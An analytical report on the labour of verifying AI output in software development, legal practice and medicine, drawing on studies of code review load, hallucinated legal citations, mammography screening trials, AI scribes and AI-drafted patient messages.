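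Tools that complete code as a developer types increased commits, which are saved changes to the code, by 40 percent. The total increase was 140 percent with agents that work alongside the developer and 180 percent with agents that work on their own. But developers worked on only 50 percent more projects and published 30 percent more releases. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the agents that work on their own, because those agents can't release software directly. The fairer comparison is therefore between 140 percent more commits and 30 percent more releases.

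Pipeline Mag reports that in a newer version with more than 500,000 developers, the estimated effect of these autonomous agents is 240 percent for commits and 80 percent for projects, but still 30 percent for releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human work that AI has not made faster. In their model, each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the effort of the people who have to deal with it. If code and human effort have equal weight in a stage, the output of that stage is

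Y = (½X⁻³ + ½L⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code and L is the amount of human effort, both set to 1 at the start. Doubling X while L stays the same raises output by 21 percent. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26 percent. The equal weights are chosen for illustration, but with any weights there is a limit that more code can't overcome.

Chen and Stratton reach a similar conclusion by simulating the next five years. Woodruff reports that software output in their model grows by 57.8 percent by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4 percent if review speeds up as fast as coding does. O'Reilly reports that Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Anthropic's Claude Code, said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slows her team down any more, and that verification, code review and security are now the bottlenecks.

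Not all of the gap between commits and releases is verification tax, because developers also have to decide what to build, polish it and find users. Each release may also contain more new code than it used to, so counting releases may understate the gain. But some of the extra code may not be worth much. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in three of the four marketplaces they studied and little change in the fourth, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Time spent reviewing an app's code is wasted if nobody wants the app, even if the reviewers find every bug.

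### Who bears the cost

In a company, the work of checking AI-written code moves from the person who writes the code to the person who approves it. Before running the survey, Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers, most of whom they chose for their heavy review loads. The interviewees described more and larger pull requests, and authors who took less responsibility for the code they submitted. An author who hasn't read the code closely can't explain it, so the reviewer has to work out what it does and why.

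In the survey, 71 percent of respondents agreed that they now concentrate more on higher-level questions such as design and intent, while 14 percent disagreed. AI can catch many small mistakes, which frees reviewers for these questions. Yet 56 percent said they put more effort into verifying that a pull request addresses the right problem. Half said review had become less useful for learning new approaches to coding, and 28 percent disagreed. If they are right, firms are putting more effort into review and losing some of the training it used to provide.

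Developers said that using AI to help with review improved quality and speed, but those who used it didn't report less difficulty keeping up with the volume. They found it more helpful to have time and support for review from their organisation, and to have authors do more of the checking before submitting code. Having authors check more doesn't necessarily reduce the total work, but it shifts some of it back to the person who generated the code.

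Other surveys suggest that too few people are available to review code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. In it, 45 percent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47 percent said their organisations let agents review code the same agents wrote. In a survey by the software company Atlassian, summarised in InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did.

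In open-source software, the author and the reviewer often don't work for the same organisation, and the reviewer may be a volunteer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about AI-authored pull requests. Most did not object to AI as such. They were willing to review a change if it was limited in scope and came with a reason, evidence of testing and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. When these are missing, the reviewer has to supply them. Rahman and colleagues call this missing work "reviewability debt".

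Even a correct contribution can have this problem. Suppose a stranger uses an agent to write a 500-line fix in ten minutes and submits it without explanation. The project's maintainer may need two hours to establish that the fix is right. If the maintainer rejects it, the stranger has lost only ten minutes, so little discourages the next such submission.

Some maintainers have begun to set conditions on AI-assisted contributions. Rahman and colleagues cite Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects they examined. While 78 percent of these policies allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74 percent required human involvement and 51 percent required contributors to disclose their use of AI. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study of 294 projects by Afroz and colleagues, in which the merge rate for one-time contributors' pull requests was 18 percent lower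 than the researchers would have expected otherwise. Some of those contributors may have written good code by hand and still been less likely to have it merged.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 AI-authored pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like. It found that 61 percent of the pull requests received no review. Of the rest, 59 percent had only AI reviewers.

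Comparison with human-written code does not clearly show that AI-written code is neglected. In projects that had both kinds, 29 percent of AI-authored pull requests and 35 percent of human-authored ones went without review. By Duma and colleagues' counts, people took part in reviewing 30 percent of all the AI-authored pull requests in those projects and 31 percent of the human-authored ones. But about a quarter of people's comments on AI-authored pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2 percent on human-authored ones. Without those and other automated commands, there were about 0.43 human comments per AI-authored pull request and 0.74 per human-authored one, and even these include remarks such as "thanks". A firm that counts every human comment as a check would therefore overstate how much checking its people do.

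### Worse drafts or more of them

Review could have slowed down because AI writes worse drafts, in which case a better model would make each draft quicker to check. It could also have slowed down because reviewers have more drafts to get through, and then the firm could submit less code or assign more people to review it.

Chen and Stratton's November estimates suggest that the rise in pull requests accounts for most of the added review labour. Pull requests rose by 35.7 percent and review labour by 43.4 percent, so labour per pull request rose by only about 6 percent (1.434/1.357 = 1.057). Both estimates have margins of error, and the calculation would understate the increase in labour per review if people now leave more pull requests unreviewed.

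In an article about its use of an AI review tool, Jellyfish also blames volume for its own developers' pull requests taking longer to get through. It says that reviewers had to divide their attention among more pull requests, and that they requested 39 percent fewer changes. This is one team's experience, reported by a company that sells software for measuring such things.

Volume doesn't easily explain why reviewers in the larger study sent more work back. Pipeline Mag reports that in the August version, the share of pull requests with requested changes rose from 13 percent to about 25 percent, while their size did not change significantly. Overloaded reviewers would be more likely to approve changes with little scrutiny, as they seem to have done at the company that ordered a doubling. Zhong and colleagues, whom Rahman and colleagues cite, analysed 278,790 review conversations and found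 that people went through 11.8 percent more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. This also suggests that the AI's drafts were worse, unless people gave it harder tasks.

Reviewers can return more drafts while labour per pull request rises only slightly. Suppose rechecking a returned draft takes half as long as the first review. Reviewing the average pull request then takes 1.065 times as long as a single review when 13 percent of drafts come back, and 1.125 times as long when 25 percent do. That is an increase of about 6 percent, which matches the estimate above. The match is partly luck, since the return rates come from the August version and the labour estimates from the November one, but it shows that drafts could have become noticeably worse without adding much to the average review time.

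Stricter rules might also explain the returned drafts. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that the company began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after AI-generated changes caused outages. The one senior engineer who could approve changes on the project looked at the junior engineer's work about once a week. Such a rule would lengthen the wait even if the code later improved. The comment figures are also ambiguous, because AI reviewers wrote 23.3 percent of review comments in the August data. If the 35 percent increase in comments includes theirs, and they wrote none before, human comments per pull request rose by only about 4 percent.

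A better test would follow human-written and AI-written pull requests through the same queue. If volume were the only cause, both would wait longer, but reviewers would send neither back more often than before. If drafts had become worse, they would send back the AI-written ones more often. Stricter rules for AI-written code would produce the same pattern, so some reviewers would also need to judge the code without knowing whether AI wrote it. Until then, the best reading is that volume caused most of the extra review labour, and that worse drafts, stricter rules or both caused the extra rounds.

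### The verification share in software

For firms like those in Chen and Stratton's study, a reasonable estimate of the verification share is about 30 percent, counting only review by colleagues. The worked example gives 32 percent, but it leaves out AI fees, which are part of the full cost. If the fees equalled a tenth of the labour cost, the share would be 29 percent. The range is wide, perhaps 25 to 45 percent, mainly because we assumed the starting share of review.

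The share of labour spent on all checking is probably higher, because developers also read and test an agent's code before submitting it, and that work probably counts as coding. If it took a quarter of the remaining coding time, checking would take 49 percent of labour. Nobody in these studies measured how much coding time goes to this checking. It may be the most useful number for a firm to collect, since developers check more as agents write more.

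Much of this checking isn't new. In the worked example, developers already spent 20 of every 100 hours on review before they had agents. Adjusted for the 13.7 percent more issues that firms now finish, review takes 25.2 hours for the same amount of finished work, 5.2 more than before. Coding takes 54.4 hours, 25.6 fewer than before. Review by colleagues now accounts for nearly a third of the labour, but the added review time offsets about a fifth of the coding time that agents save.

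## The cost of checking AI work in legal practice

A programmer can run AI-written code to see whether it works, but checking a legal brief requires someone to look up each court decision it cites. Because courts punish lawyers who file invented citations, law has an unusually good public record of failed checks. It has a much poorer record of how long checking takes.

### What a lawyer has to check

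The lawyer has to check that every case cited in an AI draft exists, that the draft describes it accurately, and that no later court has overturned it.

Checking whether a citation is real takes the least work. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free software that compares every citation in a brief with a database of more than 18 million citations. A citation missing from the database may still be real, so the lawyer has to search elsewhere.

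Checking whether a case supports the draft's argument takes longer because the lawyer has to read the case. The draft may misquote the court, cite the wrong page or attribute to the court a ruling it never made. To check whether the case is still good law, lawyers use citators, which track how later courts have treated a decision, but commercial ones require a paid subscription. Even a brief with perfect citations can harm the client. Hicks cites tests in which the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Only a lawyer who knows the client's case is likely to notice these mistakes.

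US lawyers can't avoid checking AI output by blaming the tool. According to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), the American Bar Association tells them in Formal Opinion 512 to verify AI output and supervise its use. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, notes that the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, and that the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it under Rule 11 of the federal court rules. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, reports that California's State Bar has proposed an explicit duty to verify that authorities exist and are accurate. Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing vouch for its citations, quotations and holdings (the rulings it attributes to earlier courts).

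According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a lawyer who finds checking AI work too expensive can decline the task, do it without AI, use AI only for the parts she can easily check, or redo the work in full. She can also check what she can and accept the risk on the rest, though she may be liable if it goes wrong. She can't rely on the output without any review.

### Invented citations in court filings

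Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in legal filings. It had 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. Vaquill counted 4 US entries involving lawyers from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to 12 October. A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

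The problem now seems to be shrinking. Charlotin had logged 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the first half or so of the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

Some of this decline may disappear, because many cases reach the database late. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* gave the total as 712 in December 2025. The latest total, minus the 2026 cases, is 944, about a third higher. In Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, published in May, Charlotin described a plateau of 350 to 400 decisions a quarter, but his count for the first quarter is now well above that range. An increase of only 23 percent would bring the third-quarter count up to that of the first.

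Demir reports that in 933 of 2,203 matters in the database, or 42 percent, a filing cited a real authority for a claim it did not support. A tool that only checks whether a case exists would have missed these errors.

Fines are usually modest. Vaquill counted 587 US entries involving lawyers, of which 158 had a dollar figure. The median was $3,000 and the maximum about $110,000, including awards of legal fees as well as penalties. Professional sanctions appear in 116 of the 587 entries. Dishonesty makes the consequences worse. Feldman reviewed 100 cases in *After the Hallucination* (2026) and found that candour, delay and concealment often affected how severe the consequences were. In November, Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had been dishonest about four invented cases and had committed other violations, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake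 AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

When the filer doesn't check AI work, opposing lawyers, clerks and judges have to. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a judge ordered a New York lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his false citations. Most of this checking never leads to such an award, so nobody records it as a cost of AI.

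The number of caught cases doesn't show how often AI makes mistakes. It is roughly

K = F × e × d

where F is the number of filings written with AI, e is the share that reach the court with a false citation, and d is the chance that somebody notices and the court writes about it. If lawyers and litigants submit 100,000 such filings, 1 percent contain a false citation and courts address half of those, the database gains 500 cases. If the number of filings then doubles and the share with a false citation halves, the database still gains 500.

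Nobody knows F or d. The escape rate, e, is the share of finished work containing an error that a check should have caught. It therefore depends on how carefully people check as well as on how often the AI errs. If a lawyer removes ten invented cases before filing, none of them counts toward e.

### How often legal AI is wrong

Measuring the AI itself requires asking it questions with known answers. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, 2025), the best-known study of commercial tools, found that products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or unsupported answers between 17 and 33 percent of the time. The companies have had time to improve their products, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) was still citing these figures in June.

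In a more recent comparison of legal research tools, from 2025, the testing company Vals AI gave 200 US legal questions to three smaller legal products and ChatGPT. The comparison left out the market leaders, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out. LawNext (2025) reports that all four products scored within four points of each other and that AI was more accurate than a baseline of lawyers. So a lawyer's own research needs checking too, and some of the errors in an AI draft would have been there without AI.

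Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. Early models invented or mismatched about 25 percent of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for the best model from mid-2024 but was 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which are harder to verify. A draft with twice as many citations takes about twice as long to check, even at the same error rate.

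Many legal tools first retrieve relevant texts and then have a model answer from them. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight such systems built for research on questions about EU data protection law and a national civil code. Between 8 and 48 percent of answers contained at least one claim that the reference material contradicted or did not support.

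Checking is slow even when errors are rare. One of the better systems made an average of 18 claims per answer about data protection, and about 20 percent of those answers contained a bad claim. By the study's counts, a reader would have to check more than 50 claims to find each bad one.

AI can do some of this checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and asked an AI agent using GPT-5 to find them. It caught 84.4 percent, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are correct, was 55 percent. This implies that about 41 percent of its warnings were correct, so a lawyer would have investigated roughly three false alarms for every two real errors. About a quarter of the citations in the test were bad. In a brief with fewer errors, false alarms would probably make up a larger share of the warnings.

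Demir tested ten models, most of them newer, on a task that is easier to automate. Each model read a passage citing a case and chose which of several holdings the case stood for, or chose none of them. When the correct holding was missing, ordinary language models chose one anyway 38 to 86 percent of the time. The four "decision models" return a probability for each option and write no text. The most cautious of them made the same mistake 30 percent of the time, but it also chose none for 26 percent of the items that did have a correct holding. Requiring a decision model to agree before accepting a language model's answer halved the number of wrong citations. Each model cost less than a tenth of a cent per question, so most of the cost would come from paying lawyers to resolve the disagreements.

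### Whether checking cancels the time saved

*The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that AI will often have negligible net value for lawyers. AI has no reliable connection to the facts and doesn't show how it reached its answer. Lawyers have duties of honesty and must not mislead the court, so they have to verify its output by hand, and the more work they give it, the more they have to verify. Yuvaraj presents this as a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's reply in Slaw, objects that the paper offers no new empirical evidence, and that AI can be useful even if it is bad at research, because lawyers use it for particular parts of a file.

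The best evidence against Yuvaraj comes from a randomised trial that timed whole assignments. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) had law students complete six legal tasks with a legal research tool called Vincent AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview model, or without AI. LawNext (2025) reports from an earlier version of the paper that the trial had 127 students and that AI improved the quality of work on four of the six tasks. On five of them, Vincent AI cut completion time by 14 to 37 percent and o1-preview cut it by 12 to 28 percent. These times include whatever checking the students did, so the checking didn't cancel the savings.

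However, the students missed three hallucinations in the work done with Vincent AI and 11 in the work done with o1-preview. If an assignment takes five hours without AI and four with it, an extra hour of checking would cancel the saving, and a lawyer who could be fined for a mistake might well spend that hour. Experienced lawyers may also have less to gain. Schwarcz acknowledges in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* that reviewing and correcting AI-assisted work has often been slower than producing it directly, particularly for highly skilled lawyers, though he thinks newer evidence favours AI.

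How long it takes to check AI work also depends on how the tool presents its answers. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for courts deciding debt cases in which the defendant never responded. It gives a recommendation on whether the case meets each legal requirement and highlights the supporting lines in the original filing. In a trial with 66 law students, those who had the assistant reviewed each requirement 25.9 percent faster on average and were 6.0 percent more accurate. They could check a recommendation by reading the highlighted lines, whereas a lawyer checking a citation has to find and read another document. Yuvaraj's argument is therefore more convincing for legal research than for work on a fixed set of documents.

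The court's existing review also missed many errors, so it had less to lose by changing its methods. Its attorneys spent an average of four minutes per case checking more than a dozen requirements. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that it should have rejected 4 percent outright and reduced the award in 10 percent. Another 32 percent had errors that needed correcting before the court granted judgment.

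### Sampling in document review

In another part of litigation, lawyers have found a way to check machines that takes much less work. Before trial, each side has to give the other the documents relevant to the dispute, and a large company may have millions of emails to search. Software sorts them, and lawyers read a random sample to estimate how many relevant ones it missed. US courts have allowed machine sorting since 2012, when a federal magistrate judge approved it in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. According to *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), lawyers using newer AI also draw separate samples from different groups of documents before deciding what to hand over.

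The usual measure is recall, the share of all relevant documents that the software finds. Suppose a company has a million documents, and the two sides agree that 75 percent recall is enough. The software marks 100,000 documents as relevant. Lawyers read all of these and confirm 80,000. They then read 1,500 documents drawn at random from the 900,000 that the software rejected, and find that 15 of them, or 1 percent, are relevant. This suggests that the software missed about 9,000 in total, so

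recall = 80,000 / (80,000 + 9,000) ≈ 90%

Allowing for chance in the sample, recall is probably between 84 and 94 percent, which passes the agreed test. At a minute per document, reading the sample takes 25 hours, compared with 15,000 hours for all 900,000 rejected documents.

The company spends far less on checking and still has an estimate of how many errors got through. A lawyer who stops reading the cases in her briefs also saves time, but she learns nothing about her errors. The estimate can still be wrong if the lawyers misjudge relevance, and it doesn't show whether a missed document would have decided the case.

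Sampling works here because both sides can tolerate some missed documents, but it doesn't work for the citations in a brief, where one invented case can lead to a fine. If one of 40 citations is fake, a lawyer who checks ten at random has a one in four chance of finding it.

### The verification share in law

The available data aren't enough to estimate what share of the time spent on AI-assisted legal work goes to verification. The trials timed whole tasks without timing the checking separately, and the court records don't include hours. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* describes verification as the largest use of time in AI-assisted drafting, but the trials can neither confirm nor refute this.

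The time needed to check AI work could vary widely with how thorough the check is. Suppose a brief cites 30 cases and takes ten hours without AI, including five spent reading cases. With AI, prompting and editing take three hours. Confirming that the cases exist takes one minute per case, or half an hour in total. Reading the relevant passage and checking that the case is still good law takes another ten minutes per case, which adds five hours.

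| How the lawyer works | Reading before drafting | Drafting | Checking | Total | Verification share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5 hours | 5 hours | 0 | 10 hours | 0% |
| With AI, checking only that cases exist | 0 | 3 hours | 0.5 hours | 3.5 hours | 14% |
| With AI, checking everything | 0 | 3 hours | 5.5 hours | 8.5 hours | 65% |

The careless lawyer has the lowest share among the AI users and saves the most time. The careful lawyer has a share of 65 percent, but she has added only half an hour of reading and looking up cases. She now reads the cases after the draft is written instead of before, when the same reading wasn't called checking. Lawyers already record their time for billing, so a firm could measure the change by using a separate billing code for reading cited cases, whether before or after the draft.

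## The cost of checking AI in medicine

Medicine has better evidence than law on what happens when people check less, because hospitals can follow patients and find out later which errors got through. The best evidence comes from a Swedish breast screening trial, in which radiologists using AI did 44 percent fewer readings, with no sign that they missed more cancers. Doctors also use AI to write up visits and draft replies to patients. This tends to save them a little time, but it is much less clear that they catch the AI's mistakes.

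### How a trial cut the checking in breast screening

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to regular mammograms (breast X-rays). Traditionally, two radiologists read each mammogram (double reading), and a consensus conference may then decide whether to call the woman back for more tests. Readers in such programmes look at hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The second reading is baseline checking, since radiologists checked each other's work long before they had AI.

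The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to double reading or to reading with an AI system called Transpara, which marks suspicious areas and scores each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. About a tenth of mammograms get each score, so 100 women should need about 110 readings instead of 200, a cut of 45 percent, and the actual cut was 44.2 percent.

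The radiologists who had AI also found more cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, gives the detection rates as 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. False alarms did not become more common.

To learn how many cancers the readers had missed, the researchers had to wait for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the numbers of women as 82 and 93. The researchers would accept the new method if the results ruled out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20 percent. The confidence interval runs from 35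 percent fewer to 18 percent more, so the method passed, but the 12 percent fall could be chance.

Interval cancers are a good stand-in for the escape rate, though some grew after the screening and no reader could have seen them. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 turned up between screenings. Many of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening. Some might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. MASAI did not measure how often this happened, or deaths from breast cancer.

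### What made the cut possible

The MASAI trial dropped the second reading for most mammograms, but a radiologist still read every one. The researchers used the AI score to keep second readings where they were most likely to be useful.

Cancers that screening misses can also be counted later, because they usually cause symptoms or show up at the next screening, and Sweden's breast cancer register records nearly every diagnosis. But a doctor who signs a visit note with a wrong detail may never learn of the mistake.

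Even so, the evidence took a long time to collect. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, first ran the AI on mammograms from 429 women who later developed interval cancers. During MASAI, the researchers checked results from the first 80,033 women to make sure detection hadn't fallen. They then followed every participant for two years and published the interval-cancer results in January 2026, nearly five years after the trial began. Because fewer than two women in 1,000 have an interval cancer, even groups of about 53,000 left a wide margin of error.

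The MASAI result also comes from only one version of the software. In Norwegian data, a newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1 percent for the version MASAI used. The newer version is probably better, but a hospital that installs it is relying on a system that the trial didn't test.

The cut in readings saved radiologists' time, which is scarce, but it may not have saved money. Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, modelled 1,000 women attending screening every two years from age 40 to 74. They used costs from Linköping University Hospital, where a radiologist costs €79 an hour and reads about 29 mammograms in that time. The hospital is more cautious than MASAI was and gives a second reading to mammograms that score 8 to 10.

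| Cost per 1,000 women | Double reading | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human reading | €61,729 | €41,027 |
| AI licence | €0 | €20,840 |
| All screening costs | €529,345 | €529,897 |

The licence fee offset the entire saving on radiologists. Under MASAI's own rule, screening would have cost €5,394 less than double reading. In the model, the main financial gain comes from treating cancers earlier. This assumes that every extra cancer the AI finds would otherwise have become an interval cancer, which seems optimistic given MASAI's later results.

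Lyth and colleagues also modelled a version in which no human reads the mammograms that score 7 or below. Screening costs fell by €29,376, but the health gain over double reading shrank by about half. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* reports better health effects from AI alone, which missed the fewest cancers in its model. But AI alone also produced 4,097 false positives and raised total costs by 1.35 million Singapore dollars. Removing the last human reader can therefore move spending from radiologists to follow-up tests.

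### Visit notes written by AI

An AI scribe records the conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts the visit note. The doctor then reviews, edits and signs the draft.

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to one of two AI scribes or to their usual way of working. Relative to the control group, time spent in notes fell by 9.5 percent with Nabla. It fell by 1.7 percent with Microsoft's DAX, which was too little to distinguish from zero. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, time per note fell from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds with Nabla and from 4:22 to 4:04 in the control group, so Nabla saved about 23 seconds per note.

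The saving is an average over all notes, but physicians used Nabla in only 29.5 percent of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, each AI-written note took just under three minutes, about 78 seconds less than it would have without Nabla.

A trial at the University of Wisconsin found a larger effect among 66 practitioners, who used the scribe for most of their notes. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) report that time in notes fell by 0.34 hours (about 20 minutes) per eight-hour day, after excluding a few extreme values. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* summarises an observational study of 8,581 clinicians by Rotenstein and colleagues, which found a saving of 16 minutes per eight hours of scheduled patient time. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a review of 23 studies, most of them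 low quality, that also found a moderate reduction in documentation work.

These times cover everything a doctor does in a note, including reading the draft, correcting it and adding whatever the scribe left out, so they don't show how much of the time is spent checking. A doctor who reads 240 words a minute would need 75 seconds to read a 300-word note in full, about as long as Nabla seems to have saved. The saving is real if the doctors in the trial were already reading every word, but if they were skimming, reading properly would remove most of it.

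Some errors are easy to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes an AI scribe in a Dutch cardiology clinic that wrote "plantenzorg" (plant care) instead of pantoprazole, a stomach drug. An omission is harder to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong, and the doctor has to remember what the patient said.

Omissions were also the most common error when physicians at the University of California, Davis, rated 356 AI-drafted notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) found that 18 percent of the drafts left out something important, 11.5 percent contained invented information and 9.3 percent wrongly included or misattributed something from the conversation. In 5.3 percent, an error could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start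 taking aspirin, which the doctor hadn't proposed. If the sample was typical, the drafts of about 400 of the 7,545 notes in the pilot contained an error that serious.

Physicians typically changed 9 percent of the words in the draft notes and left 14.9 percent of the notes untouched. This light editing isn't evidence of carelessness, because they found nothing wrong with 68 percent of the drafts they rated. Some physicians changed 2 percent of the words on average and others 69 percent, a difference that probably reflects their writing habits as much as the drafts.

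We therefore know roughly how often AI scribes make mistakes, but not how many of those mistakes reach the patient's record. *From authoring to editing* points out that relying on a doctor's review assumes that the doctor does the review and does it well, and that the published evidence covers neither. Notes written by people contain errors too, so it also matters how many errors reached the record before AI. In one blind comparison, covered in EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes*, human notes scored higher than those of 11 AI scribes. An Australian study, *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human*, found no significant difference.

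Some hospitals pay another person to check the AI's draft note before the doctor does. I.M. Matters' *Ambient documentation appears to reduce clinician workload* (2025) describes a Massachusetts health system where a virtual scribe, working remotely, reviewed and finalised each draft. Doctors did less work after hours, but partly because the scribes did the checking instead.

### Replies to patients drafted by AI

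Patients can write to their doctors through an online portal, and some hospitals' record systems now draft a reply to each message. The clinician can edit the draft or write a new reply.

Clinicians mostly write their replies to patients from scratch, even when AI has drafted one. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4 percent of drafts. The system drafted replies to all messages, including the 80 percent that never got an answer. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message, but warns that reviewing drafts could offset it.

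Even brief checking could take more time than AI drafts save. Suppose 100 messages arrive, and clinicians answer 20 of them and use the AI draft for four, saving 80 seconds in total. Glancing at each of the other 96 drafts for one second would take 96 seconds, which is more than they saved.

Drafts also tend to be too long. In one example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, the draft had 103 words and the physician's reply had 59. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covered 35 studies and found that clinicians nearly always had to edit drafts in live use and that the drafts did not consistently save time. Timothy Burdick worked on a study of 146,000 portal conversations, described in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). He says in Today's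 Hospitalist's *Writing patient messages with AI* that a doctor who has to edit 75 percent of a draft may take longer than if they had written the reply from scratch. His team thinks shorter drafts in the doctor's own style would help.

Researchers have tested whether doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients, but not in AI-drafted notes. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation by Biro and colleagues, who gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of these four, and only one physician dealt with all of them. Yet 90 percent of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

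For each faulty draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians left the error in. According to epocrates, 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts went out unedited, which is seven to nine physicians per draft. So at least four physicians edited each draft without correcting the error. A hospital that counted edited drafts as checked would have been wrong about those replies.

In the simulation, about 15 percent of all replies went out with an error (4/18 × 2/3). The rate in a real clinic depends on how often the drafts are wrong. If one draft in 50 contained an error and doctors still missed two-thirds of the errors, 1.3 percent of the replies based on drafts would be wrong. Doctors might miss a larger share, because people are worse at spotting rare problems. But they may also be more careful with their own patients than with invented ones.

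### How AI affects the people who check it

Other studies suggest that doctors don't always catch AI's mistakes. Sánchez cites experiments in which people reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still followed a model's bad advice. A radiologist who has seen the AI's marks is therefore not an independent check on it. MASAI avoids this problem because it measured how well the radiologist and the AI did together.

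Doctors can also reject good advice. In a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning, physicians scored 76 percent with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 scored 92 percent on its own. The physicians must have overruled many correct answers or never asked the right questions. Counting the AI errors that doctors miss doesn't capture this harm, because the doctors' checking made the result worse.

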